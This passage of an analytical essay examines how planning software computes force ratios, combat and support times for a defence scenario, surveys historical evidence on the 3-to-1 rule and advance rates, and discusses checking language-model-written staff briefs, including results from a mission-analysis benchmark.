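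Some of these omissions are large enough to reverse a ratio. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who collected data on battles, estimated that a defender's position and terrain multiply its strength by between 1.3 and more than 3. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Tag 3-1 Rule*, even a hasty defence in gently rolling country with some vegetation adds more than 50%. Raising Blue's 0.45 by half would cut Red's advantage from 1.7 to about 1.1, and tripling it would put Blue ahead by more than 1.7 to 1. Applying such a multiplier to FOI's results would count the defender's advantage twice, though, because the model already distinguishes hasty from deliberate defence when it looks up losses.

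The fighting around Kursk in 1943 suggests how much the quality of troops can matter. In 18 Soviet attacks, the attackers outnumbered the Germans by 1.43 to 1 and lost 6.04 men for each German casualty, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Category Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming*. The advantage of defending does not explain all of this, because the Germans still inflicted almost 2.5 casualties for each of their own when they attacked, even though they had fewer troops than the defenders.

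Adding up values also makes units interchangeable. In the monograph *Combat Power Analysis is Combat Power Density*, Zanella (2012), a US Army major, cites a table that rates an Apache helicopter battalion at 5.00 and a light infantry battalion at 0.4. He asks whether the helicopters are really 12.5 times as effective when the mission is to seize and hold ground in thick jungle. A sum also leaves out the benefit of tanks, infantry and artillery working together, which is the main reason armies combine them.

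Drones are the most obvious gap in the table today. A battalion with hundreds of them and a battalion with none get the same combat value. A staff could add a drone company to the table, but it would have to decide what fraction of a Bradley battalion the company is worth, and that fraction would change with the weather, the enemy's jamming and the number of drones left.

### Where combat values come from

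The numbers in FOI's table descend from a method that US Army analysts devised in the early 1970s to compare NATO's forces with the Warsaw Pact's. They scored each weapon for firepower, mobility and survivability, and combined the scores into a weapon effectiveness index:

index = a × firepower + b × mobility + c × survivability

The weights a, b and c came from military experts. Analysts multiplied each weapon's index by the number of those weapons in a unit, weighted the results by category, such as tanks or artillery, and added them up. They set the category weights by surveying 109 mid-ranking officers from across NATO. On this scale a US armoured division scored 47,490 in 1983. The weights behind that five-digit score are averaged opinions, not measurements. Zanella writes that the method had fallen out of favour with the Army's modellers by the late 1980s.

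The practice of scoring units survived at the Army's Command and General Staff College, which put tables of unit values in its student workbooks and later in a spreadsheet that staffs adopted informally. The college stopped updating the workbooks in the early 2000s, when the Army was concentrating on irregular warfare, and produced a new calculator with new scores in 2012. In *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the Dupuy Institute could not establish exactly how the Army had derived these scores, but suspected that they came from runs of an unnamed combat model. If so, a simulation that uses the scores relies partly on the results of another simulation.

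Schubert and colleagues cite Zanella's monograph and a version of the calculator dated 2021. Some values have changed. The Apache battalion has gone from 5.00 to 4.5 and the light infantry battalion from 0.4 to 0.48, so one Apache battalion is now worth 9.4 light infantry battalions instead of 12.5. FOI's paper does not explain the changes. It also equips the force defending Sweden with American vehicles, presumably because the table lists those.

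Zanella had two main complaints about the American tables. They stopped at battalions, so staffs had to divide the values to represent smaller units, which Zanella considered inherently inaccurate. They also reflected a 1997 idea of combat power, from before the Army added elements such as intelligence, information and sustainment. Zanella calls the method "still relevant and valid" for conventional forces in one chapter of the monograph, but says in another that it is not useful in the contemporary environment.

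One part of that criticism looks dated now that the war in Ukraine has brought the equipment in the tables back into use. In 2012 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would again need a value for a battalion of T-72s. But the values assume that armoured vehicles are about as hard to destroy as they were before cheap drones. If drones hurt a tank battalion more than they hurt dispersed infantry, the old values are too high for tanks relative to infantry, and updating the list of vehicles alone won't correct them.

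### The 3-to-1 rule

A staff usually compares its force ratio with a rule of thumb, the best known being that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The US Army has a short list of planning ratios, which Zanella gives as 3 to 1 for attacking a prepared position, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty attack and 1 to 1 for a counterattack. A defender needs 1 to 2.5 in a hasty position and 1 to 3 in a prepared one, and can delay an enemy at 1 to 6. According to the Army's 2010 planning manual, a force that meets the relevant ratio has historically had a 50% chance of success.

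By this list, Blue's 1 to 1.7 on Rådmansö is ample for defence, but planning ratios are based on the assumption that the defenders are in the enemy's way. Blue does worse in FOI's model, probably because Red has several routes and drives past any box that Blue has left empty.

The rule's origin is uncertain. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) traces it to the American Civil War. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, placed its origin in Europe between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. He had used the rule in 1982 to argue that the Soviet Union could not win a quick victory in Central Europe, which led to a long dispute in the journal *International Security*.

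Joshua Epstein, another analyst, objected that users of the rule had to specify which units they were counting and then show that history supported it. He used a database of 601 battles that Trevor Dupuy's organisation had compiled for the Army. Zanella reports that attackers had won with less than 3 to 1 in 59% of them. Mearsheimer replied that soldiers of many countries had reached the same rule from their own experience, and that General William DePuy, who had no connection with Dupuy's database, had reported that Army wargames confirmed it. Mearsheimer conceded that no scientific survey of past battles had proved the rule.

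Mearsheimer also questioned the database, and this objection has some merit. Four US military history institutions that checked the database found problems with its sources, and Zanella concludes that it can neither prove nor disprove the rule. Trevor Dupuy defended the research in a 1989 article, and the editors then closed the debate, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016).

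The institute has since assembled a later set of division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991. The Dupuy Institute's *Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019) gives outcomes for 672 of them, then removes 102 in which the attacker made only a limited effort. These are the remaining 570:

| Attacker's strength for each 1 of the defender's | Attacker won | Engagements |
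|---|---|---|
| Under 0.50 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 52% | 62 |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 62% | 133 |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 66% | 108 |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 80% | 49 |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 83% | 48 |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 70% | 40 |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 76% | 29 |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 73% | 55 |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20 or more | 100% | 19 |

Attackers with higher force ratios won more often, but their success rate did not jump at 3 to 1. It was lower just above that ratio than just below it, though with 40 to 50 engagements in each group the difference could easily be chance. If 3 to 1 gave an even chance of winning, attackers with lower ratios should have lost more often than they won, but those between 1 to 1 and 3 to 1 won about 69% of the time.

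The same figures allow a rough test of how well the force ratio predicts outcomes. Forecasting an attacker's victory at 3 to 1 or better, and failure below that ratio, would have been right about 47% of the time. Forecasting an attacker's victory in every engagement would have been right 69% of the time, as would forecasting one unless the attacker was outnumbered. In this set, therefore, knowing which side was larger adds almost nothing to knowing which side attacked.

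A staff cannot read the table as a list of odds for its own attack. Commanders generally attack when they expect to win, and one who attacks at 1.2 to 1 often knows of an advantage, such as a gap in the defences or an exhausted enemy. The 62% success rate is for attacks that commanders thought worth making, and it would probably be lower for attacks ordered at random at the same ratio.

The odds also vary from war to war. The Dupuy Institute's *Category War by Numbers* gives separate figures for the Second World War, in which attackers with between half the defender's strength and near equality won 30% of 50 engagements. In the full set, before the institute removed the limited attacks, attackers at these odds won 42% of 77 engagements, so they must have won about 64% of the other 27. From 1600 to 1900, attackers with about a quarter to a half of the defender's numbers won 54% of their battles,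 although there were only 13.

Defenders of the rule have a better reply than professional consensus, which is that Mearsheimer's rule concerns concentration at a weak point, while the institute's ratios cover whole divisions. An attacker with 1.5 to 1 across a division's front might have had 3 to 1 where it broke through. The institute also appears to count people, whereas a staff's software adds up combat values. Its data are strong evidence against a general requirement for 3 to 1 across a division, but they do not test the local version of the rule or show whether a ratio of combat values would have predicted outcomes better than a count of soldiers.

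The force ratio does no better at predicting losses. According to a 1958 Army manual, an attacker with a 5-to-1 advantage would lose a fifth as many troops as the defender. Under RAND's 1992 rule, an attacker with a 3-to-1 advantage against prepared defences loses the same percentage of troops as the defender, and so three times as many people. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against casualties for 243 older battles and 628 modern engagements and found mostly noise and no support for these rules. It suggests that numbers are one of several factors that decide who wins, and that the outcome then affects casualties. FOI's model and the Army's calculator both use the force ratio directly to look up losses in a table.

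### Better armies with fewer troops

The Dupuy Institute's *Tag Trevor N. Dupuy* records Dupuy's view that an outnumbered force that won must have had the greater combat power, once leadership, position and everything else were counted. He never claimed that numbers were unimportant. His view may be true, but it is hard to use before a battle. If the evidence for a force's superior combat power is that it won, the claim can never be wrong and cannot forecast anything.

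In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to measure the "everything else" more directly. Biddle argues that explanations of victory have relied too much on numbers and technology and too little on force employment, the way an army uses its troops, including how well they use cover, disperse, and combine movement with supporting fire. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, Biddle studied three cases that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers and technology (the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British breakout in Normandy in 1944 and the Gulf War of 1991), analysed statistics on past conflicts, and ran experiments in a computer simulation. Force employment did better than the rival theories in all three kinds of test.

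The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports that empirical studies have found material resources, such as defence budgets, numbers of soldiers and stockpiles, to be "no better than a coin toss at predicting victory in battle". This does not contradict the upward trend in the Dupuy Institute's table, because a national stockpile is a much cruder measure than the troops present at a battle. But it is a reason not to assume that the better-equipped country is likely to win any given fight.

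Other scholars have used democracy, Western culture or good relations between soldiers and politicians to explain what numbers cannot. Michael Beckley, then at Columbia University, argued that these factors matter less than they seem to and that economic development explains more. Another review, *Military Power* (2005), reads Biddle as giving force employment a role as large as those of numbers and technology. On that reading, a staff still needs the ratio, but also needs to consider force employment and technology.

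Judgement has no proven advantage either. Biddle called the record of predictions based on skill, morale and leadership "poor", according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). An officer who rejects a calculated force ratio of 1.7 to 1 because "our troops are better" may be right, but the officer's own forecast needs testing as much as the calculation does.

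### Questions to ask of a displayed ratio

The Army's own manual of 2014 warned planners not to recommend a course of action solely on the arithmetic of force ratios. More recently, Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski, in *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, a guide from the Army's Sergeants Major Academy, note that AI tools can now help with the analysis and leave its interpretation to senior leaders. To interpret a ratio, an officer needs answers to some fairly dull questions:

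- **Which side comes first?** FOI's loss table puts friendly forces first, the Dupuy Institute puts the attacker first, and a display may do either. A bare "1.7" could be good news or bad.
- **What did the software count?** It could be people, vehicles, platoons or combat values. On Rådmansö, platoons give 2.3 to 1 and combat values 1.7 to 1.
- **Which units are in the total, and can they all fight at the same time?** Artillery outside the boundary may still be in range, and a reserve inside it may be an hour away.
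- **How much of the enemy has anyone seen?** If sensors usually find half of the enemy's vehicles, the ratio needs a range. Someone should also say whether the software has already added an estimate for the unseen half.
- **Which table supplied the values, and which entry matters most?** For Red it is the BMP-3, which makes up more than two-thirds of the total. An officer with five minutes should check that one.
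- **What would change the decision?** If the plan works at anything up to 2.5 to 1, an argument about 1.5 or 1.7 is a waste of time. If it fails at 1.8, the staff should find out about the terrain, the ammunition and the drones before it relies on 1.7.
- **How have this tool's earlier ratios compared with what happened?** A former officer who commented on the Dupuy Institute's 2017 article recalled that staffs would check a rough ratio against 3 to 1 and then guess, and that they judged every course of action to be feasible. It had not occurred to the officer, until long after leaving the Army, to write the predictions down and compare them with the after-action review.

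## Reading movement, support and combat times

Software often converts a force ratio into a time. FOI's model, for example, uses the ratio to estimate how long a fight will last. A staff can compare that estimate with how long help will take to arrive, which a tactical summary may give as a single support time. That figure could be the time for reinforcements to drive there, for an air strike to arrive or for a truck to deliver shells, and it may leave out the preparation each needs.

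### A reserve 15 kilometres away

Travel time is the easiest part to calculate:

travel time = road distance ÷ average speed

Schubert and colleagues have every Blue unit drive at 30 kilometres an hour, so a reserve 15 kilometres away arrives in 30 minutes. At 10 kilometres an hour, on a damaged road or in the dark, it takes 90 minutes. In Ukraine the reserve might have to walk. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones make it difficult to move vehicles within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry march 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. At 4 kilometres an hour, a 15-kilometre march takes three and three-quarter hours.

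These figures leave out everything that happens before the first vehicle moves and after it stops. In this invented timeline, the reserve is a company of 15 vehicles driving at 10 kilometres an hour:

| Event | Time | Minutes since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion under attack asks for the reserve | 14:00 | 0 |
| The brigade commander approves | 14:20 | 20 |
| The reserve receives its order | 14:25 | 25 |
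| The first vehicle leaves, after loading and a briefing | 14:55 | 55 |
| It arrives, after 90 minutes' driving and 15 in a queue at a bridge | 16:40 | 160 |
| The last vehicle arrives | 16:48 | 168 |
| The reserve has taken over its positions | 17:20 | 200 |

A program could display the support time as 90, 105, 160 or 200 minutes, depending on when it starts and stops counting. A battalion that can hold for 120 minutes looks safe if the program displays 90 or 105, but it needs to hold for 200.

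The eight minutes between the arrival of the first vehicle and the last is the column's length divided by its speed. Fifteen vehicles 100 metres apart form a column 1.4 kilometres long. At the same spacing and speed, a hundred vehicles would stretch over almost 10 kilometres, and the last would arrive about an hour after the first.

An officer reading a time given for a reserve should ask which event it is measured from and what the reserve can do at the end of it. Even a time measured from when the order was issued can mislead, because the unit may receive the order much later. In one British operation in Tunisia in 1943, the New Zealand headquarters may have received its orders 33 hours after its superiors issued them.

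### Getting ready to move

That delay comes from Tilley, Rowland and Pearce (2004), in *Historical Analysis for the Realistic Representation of Time in Combat Simulations*, a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They collected the times between orders and attacks in operations from 1940 to 1944 and in the 1991 Gulf War, because simulations tended to skip the delays between events. For a division that was already in the middle of an operation, they found:

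hours from the division's orders to its attack = 2.9 + 0.17 × kilometres to the start line

At 15 kilometres this gives about five and a half hours. When the time is counted from the orders of the corps (the headquarters above the division), the formula is 3.7 + 0.49 × kilometres, which gives 11 hours. At the start of a new operation it is 21 + 0.77 × kilometres, which gives nearly 33 hours. The drive accounts for only half an hour of each total.

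A company waiting beside its vehicles should be much quicker than a division, which has thousands of soldiers. Each formula is also based on only 13 to 17 attacks. The two formulas for the middle of an operation leave out attacks that commanders had timed for darkness or first light, so they can't be used for a plan that waits for nightfall. But they include the time taken up by briefings, queues and confusion, which a calculation from road speed leaves out. The British armoured division in the Gulf took 92.5 hours to prepare and cover 93 kilometres, which puts it on the same line as the divisions of the Second World War. Software that drafts orders might now reduce the fixed time in the formula, though someone would have to measure that.

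Tilley and colleagues found congestion in every operation they studied, but most attacking forces still reached the start line on time. A planned move is therefore fairly predictable if the plan allows for preparation. The main exception was on D-Day, when crowded beach exits and minefields delayed the tanks due to support a brigade's attack towards Caen. The crews of the self-propelled guns supporting the same attack judged by eye that a minefield might be a dummy, took the risk and reached their rendezvous in time. A program probably could not have predicted that decision.

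### Shells and aircraft

There is no general formula for how long fire support takes. For artillery, the staff has to add up the time to pass the request, approve it, assign a battery and prepare the guns, plus the shell's flight time. Software such as Maven can speed up the fire order, but it can't free a battery that is busy with another target.

Response times for aircraft vary much more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a planning cycle in which a strike comes three or four days after headquarters issues its guidance, and the target list closes 36 hours before the day's missions begin. One of the two saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders keep a few aircraft on call for urgent targets. If a summary lists air support at 20 minutes, that figure presumably depends on one of these aircraft being free, which may not be the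 case when the next battalion asks.

### What an ammunition estimate needs

An artillery battery needs to know whether its next delivery will arrive before it runs out:

time left = rounds on hand ÷ rounds fired per hour

resupply time = ordering + loading + travel + unloading

Suppose a battery last reported 240 rounds, it fires 60 an hour, and a delivery takes two hours. It seems to have four hours of ammunition, with two hours to spare. But if it has fired 150 rounds since the report, it has 90 left and will run out in an hour and a half, 30 minutes before the trucks arrive. The same software would produce either answer, with correct arithmetic, depending on which count it was given.

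Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's case study of ammunition resupply divides the Army's process into four steps. Planners forecast what the guns will need, find out what they have, order the difference and arrange delivery. The first two columns below follow the case study, and the third gives a likely consequence of a gap.

| Data needed | Where they are now | What a gap could do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected firing | Maven holds the targets that staffs have developed or are working on | Hide a shortage until the guns are nearly empty |
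| Rounds on hand and fired | Artillery units, which send supply reports with forecasts for the next 24 to 72 hours | Make the ammunition appear to last longer than it will |
| Stocks further back, and loads on the road | Depots and supply points | Send trucks to a depot that has run out |
| Trucks, drivers and escorts | Individual transport companies | Count a truck that has no driver |
| Condition and safety of roads | Army engineers are still developing tools for this | Choose a route that is blocked or under fire |

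Much of this data is still in units' own slides and spreadsheets, although an Army project called LOG TAK is trying to digitize the supply reports and make them more accurate. The people who keep the other data are often reluctant to share them because they reasonably worry that outsiders will misunderstand the figures or find mistakes. The Pentagon made better data sharing a goal 20 years ago, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little progress since then in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers.

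They propose extending Maven so that it keeps a draft order up to date and can produce a delivery plan in minutes. They compare the scheduling problem to the one that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve. The comparison is mathematically fair, though they acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under fire. Those companies also have current data on their vehicles and warehouses, while the Army lacks such data on its own. Even with the data, faster planning would shorten only the ordering part of the resupply time, and the trucks would take as long as before.

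A program may give an answer even when data is missing, for example by using yesterday's stock figures or assuming that every truck has a driver. In an air-planning example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target needs four missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots can fire. A squadron has two available pilots and two suitable jets, each able to carry two missiles. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the database, the software can't determine whether the squadron can do the job, and someone has to ask. A resupply estimate that disclosed such gaps would read, "Two hours if a truck and driver are free. No stock report since 06:00."

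### How the model times a fight

FOI's model calculates the length of a fight from the area where it takes place:

combat time = length of the box ÷ advance rate

The length is the square root of the box's area, so a box of 4 square kilometres is 2 kilometres long. The advance rate comes from a table by Trevor Dupuy, which the Dupuy Institute's *Advance Rates in Combat* (2023) reprints. It gives kilometres per day for several types of division (one column is for horse cavalry) against three kinds of defence. For a mechanised division crossing 2 kilometres, a selection of its rows gives these times in hours:

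| Attacker's power for each 1 of the defender's | Hasty defence | Prepared defence | Fortified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.10 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1.26 to 1.45 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 1.46 to 1.75 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 1.76 to 2.25 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 3.01 to 4.25 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

An error in the force ratio therefore becomes an error in time. If the staff believes the attacker has 1.7 times the defenders' power but the true figure is 2.1, the defenders have 10 hours instead of 14. The times also jump between rows of the table. Without interpolation, a ratio of 1.45 gives 19 hours and a ratio of 1.46 gives 14.

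Mistaking a hasty defence for a prepared one at least doubles the estimated combat time. In FOI's model, the type of defence depends on how long the defenders have been in the box before the attackers arrive, so a wrong travel time can cause a wrong combat time. If Blue's platoons drive at 10 kilometres an hour instead of 30, they may have time only for a hasty defence, and at a ratio of 1.7 the combat time falls from 14 hours to six.

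The size of the box matters just as much. If an analyst draws it 4 kilometres long instead of 2, the combat time doubles, even though the soldiers and the ground are the same.

Dupuy called these rates "unmodified" and supplied factors to adjust them. Difficult terrain can cut an armoured force's rate to a fifth, a river or minefield can halve it, and night halves it too. With a terrain factor of 0.5 and an obstacle factor of 0.8, the 14 hours become 34. FOI's model uses the unmodified rates. *Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Advance Rate Verities* (Woodford, 2016) also lists inadequate supply among the things Dupuy found to slow an advance, but his factors don't cover it, so an attacker short of fuel would get the same rate as one with full tanks.

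### Division rates for platoons

The table's rates are for divisions, but FOI's model moves platoons. Suppose Blue's delaying platoon on Rådmansö meets four BMP-3 platoons, at a force ratio of 2.6 to 1, in a box 2 kilometres long. The rate against a hasty defence or delay is 13 kilometres a day, so the platoon would hold them up for 3.7 hours. That seems too long, and if the real delay were much shorter, more of Red's force might reach Blue's main position at the same time.

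Helmbold's (1990) study for the US Army, *Rates of Advance in Historical Land Combat Operations*, found that small units seemed to advance two or three times as fast as large ones while actively attacking. "Small" meant fewer than about 1,000 people, which easily includes a platoon. The data were widely scattered, so the finding is a better reason to doubt the 3.7-hour figure than a basis for correcting it.

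The US Army and the Marine Corps each publish a separate table of rates for brigades and smaller units. The Dupuy Institute noticed that the tables appear identical, except that the Army's rates are in kilometres per hour and the Marines' in kilometres per day. It thinks this is a typing error. A programmer who copied the rates from the wrong manual would make every fight 24 times too long or too short.

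### How widely advance rates vary

In the article that reprints the table, the Dupuy Institute warns that force ratios have no direct relationship with advance rates. Attackers with higher force ratios win more often, and winners advance further, but a staff can infer little else from the ratio. In 142 engagements in Western Europe in 1943–45 in which the attackers won without breaking through, they outnumbered the defenders by 2.17 to 1 on average and advanced 2 kilometres a day. In 73 such engagements on the Eastern Front in 1943, the average ratio was 1.62 to 1, but the attackers advanced 5.8 kilometres a day.

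Breakthrough speeds also varied, averaging 2.53 kilometres a day in Italy and 11.43 at Kursk, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Category Eastern Front*. At these rates, crossing 2 kilometres would take about 19 hours in Italy and four at Kursk.

Helmbold compared force ratios with advance rates in 634 battles and found that the ratio predicted advance rates worse than any other single measure tested. The best of the sound models explained about a third of the variation in advance rates, and their predictions were often wrong by a factor of two or three. Those models also used each side's casualties, which nobody knows before the battle. Helmbold concluded that advance rates might be largely a matter of chance.

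Dupuy's table can be partly defended because Helmbold compared numbers of troops, whereas the table is based on combat power, which for Dupuy included factors such as leadership and position. Dupuy himself argued strongly that force ratios do not determine advance rates. But this defence does little to support FOI's model, which looks up the advance rate using a ratio of combat values that leaves those factors out.

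Combat times are hard to estimate partly because armies in battle stand still most of the time, 90 to 99% of it by Helmbold's estimate. Dividing distance by speed gives only the time spent moving, while the length of the fight depends mainly on why the attackers stop and when they start again. Tilley and colleagues found cautious commanders in about 60% of the operations they studied. Once an attack became hesitant, the defenders had time to bring up reinforcements, which slowed it further.

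In half of those operations, the advance took at least twice as long as planned. On average, the attackers achieved 45% of the planned rate, and the middle half of the cases fell between 22% and 70%. At those rates, an advance that a staff expects to take six hours would probably take between 9 and 27 hours. The sample was small, and it left out several clear failures, so the true delays may be longer.

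Some advances in the war in Ukraine have been slower than any in Dupuy's table, whose lowest rate for a mechanised division is a kilometre a day. According to CSIS, Russian forces averaged about 70 metres a day towards Pokrovsk over nearly two years and about 15 around Chasiv Yar. Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive of September 2022 was much faster, averaging 7,400 metres a day in CSIS's figures, as reported by Defence Matters. Russian gains were still slow in August 2026, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). These averages include long periods without an attack, so they can't be used to time a single fight. They show that rates based on earlier wars may be far too fast for a front full of drones and mines.

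### Planning with a range

Advance rates are skewed, with many slow advances and a few very fast ones, so it makes more sense to multiply and divide an estimate by a factor than to add and subtract a fixed margin. If FOI's combat times were as accurate as Helmbold's best models, which is probably optimistic, a staff could divide and multiply the 14 hours by three, giving a range of about 4½ to 41 hours. The fight could still be shorter or longer than that.

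The range changes what the commander should do. With single figures, the defenders hold for 14 hours and the reserve drives for 30 minutes, so the commander seems to have more than 13 hours to decide. If the defenders hold for only 4½ hours and the reserve needs the 200 minutes in the timeline, the battalion has to ask for help within 70 minutes of the start of the attack.

A reserve sent that early can't then go anywhere else. Helmbold recommended putting less effort into predicting advance rates and more into making plans that work despite the variation. Here, the staff could load and brief the reserve before anyone asks for it. This would save half an hour however long the fight lasted, and the commander would have 100 minutes to decide instead of 70.

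## Checking a brief written by a language model

Commanders usually get force ratios and combat times from a brief, which a language model may have written. If the staff's notes give a combat time of "14 hours, possibly as little as 4½", a model shortening the notes may write "about 14 hours". The shorter version contains nothing false, but a commander who relies on it may call the reserve too late. Checking such a brief therefore means looking for omissions as well as errors.

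### From packet to brief

The staff gives the model instructions and a packet of documents, typically a higher headquarters' order, an intelligence summary, lists of units and the staff's own estimates. The model then generates the brief a word or part of a word at a time from the instructions, the packet and the text so far. Many models write out some reasoning first, but nothing in the process guarantees that every important item in the packet reaches the brief unless the staff adds its own check.

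A large packet can run to nearly 40,000 words, so a 3,000-word brief has room for about one word in thirteen. Suppose an order forbids firing across a river before 18:00 because refugees are using the ford. An officer can find the error if the model writes 16:00 instead by checking the time against the order, but if the model omits the restriction, the battalion may shell the ford even if every statement in the brief is true.

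Staffs accept this risk because the models save a lot of time. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes an April exercise in Louisiana by the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division. The commander said the brigade could send out a warning order, the early notice of a mission, in under half an hour. The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 short battlefield reports in ten days.

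Three of the brigade's staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a use that seems safer. A plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defence for 20 minutes while software transcribed the talk. Half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the Army's format. The officers had already chosen what mattered, and anyone in the room could notice if the draft left it out. With 25,000 reports, hardly anyone can have read the originals to make that check. Neither account measures what the software left out.

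The same officers found that the model's drafts had wrong unit names, travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, and phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate an advance) in reverse order. Some drafts gave plausible names to control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, that were not in the original order. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume a draft had already been checked.

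### Leaving the sums to a calculator

An error of an hour would use up most of the 70 minutes that the battalion in the earlier example had to ask for its reserve. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) explain how such errors arise in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*. In May 2025 the US Army War College tried out Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI, in a war game. When asked for a movement time, Donovan guessed an answer from its data instead of calculating it. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable.

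Part of this criticism is out of date. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the college's version of Donovan that July ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are far better at arithmetic, and many can run a calculator themselves. A staff still has good reason to leave the arithmetic to a calculator, because an officer can repeat and check its answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day, and its answers changed for no apparent reason. Such changes hardly matter in a list of ideas, but a support time must stay the same between two drafts of the same order.

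The work might divide as follows:

| Work | Who or what should do it | Error to expect if a model does it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times, force ratios, ammunition left | Calculator, using current unit data | A plausible number with no sum behind it |
| Distances, lines of sight, the order of phase lines | Map tool | Places in the wrong order or too close together |
| Names of units and control measures | Look-up in the order or a database | A convincing name that does not exist |
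| Finding tasks, limits and deadlines in a long order | Language model, then an officer | Some of them missing |
| Format, timelines and redrafts | Language model, then an officer | A changed meaning after tidying |

The model can still write the sentence around a number if it copies the number from the calculator and the brief shows the number's source. Maps are harder to combine with prose. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, found that a planning tool built on a language model produced useful plans for some scenarios, but that its outputs were inconsistent and its graphics were weak.

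### MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) measures omissions directly. It had twenty language models carry out mission analysis for ten crises, and every model wrote at least three briefs for each crisis. Planning experts invented the events but used real countries and geography. Each crisis comes with ten to twelve documents, including unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The instructions list twelve parts that the brief must cover, tell the model to use only those documents, and set a limit of 3,000 words. The researchers removed any text past the limit before grading.

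The experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. A brief can meet some of them by repeating a fact from one document. Others require combining several facts, or making a judgement that appears nowhere in the packet. About one requirement in eight describes a wrong move the brief should avoid. Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs, and its grades matched those of four human planners about as well as the planners' grades matched one another.

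Meeting a requirement earns 9 points if it is critically important, 5 if it is important and 2 if it is slightly important. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The severity-weighted score is:

score = (points earned − points lost) ÷ all the points that a brief could earn

In this invented example, a battalion has to hold a bridge:

| What the brief contains | Points | Brief A | Brief B |
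|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge must stay intact so that the division can cross | 9 | Yes | No |
| The battalion may not fire across the river without permission | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The commander needs to know where the enemy's reserve is | 5 | No | Yes |
| Fog is likely at dawn | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong move: an unconfirmed report of tanks, presented as fact | −5 | Yes | No |

Brief A earns 16 points and loses 5, scoring 11 out of a possible 21, or 0.52. Brief B earns 12 and loses none, scoring 0.57. B also gets more items right, four out of five against three, because avoiding a wrong move counts as a right answer. But B never mentions that the bridge must stay intact, and most commanders would probably prefer A. A staff choosing between tools should read the individual failures as well as the totals.

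### Good on limits, poor on decisions

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, while Gemma 4 31B came last with 38% of items right and a score of 0.302. Ten crises are too few to separate closely ranked models. Unusually, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its briefs mid-sentence, including all five for one crisis, which a staff would want to find out before a real crisis.

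Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of sixteen of the models to see where they failed. The models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that needed inference. The results also varied by planning step:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits: what the force must do and must not do | 72% |
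| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Force and resource analysis | 41% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Commander's information needs | 31% |

Limits are probably easiest for the models because an order tends to state them outright. The models had the most trouble anticipating what the commander would have to decide. One brief by Claude Opus 5 included a question about whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but not about whether the follow-on plans for going ashore were ready. It also did not connect the carrier question to the recommendation the commander would have to make to the national leadership.

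The 31% may be a little harsh. The experts wrote the requirements using documents the models never saw, including lists of the commander's information needs from a finished analysis. A model that asked different but sensible questions could have failed the requirements drawn from those documents.

When a brief failed to meet a requirement, the researchers sorted the failure by keywords in the grader's explanation. They classed 60% of these failures as omissions, 8% as incomplete answers and about 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements. They could not classify 28% by keyword. Omissions dominate partly because these requirements test whether the brief contains something. The grader also works without the packet, so an invented unit name goes unnoticed unless a requirement happens to cover it. The Louisiana brigade's list of errors is a reason to keep checking for false statements too.

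### "Willing regional partners"

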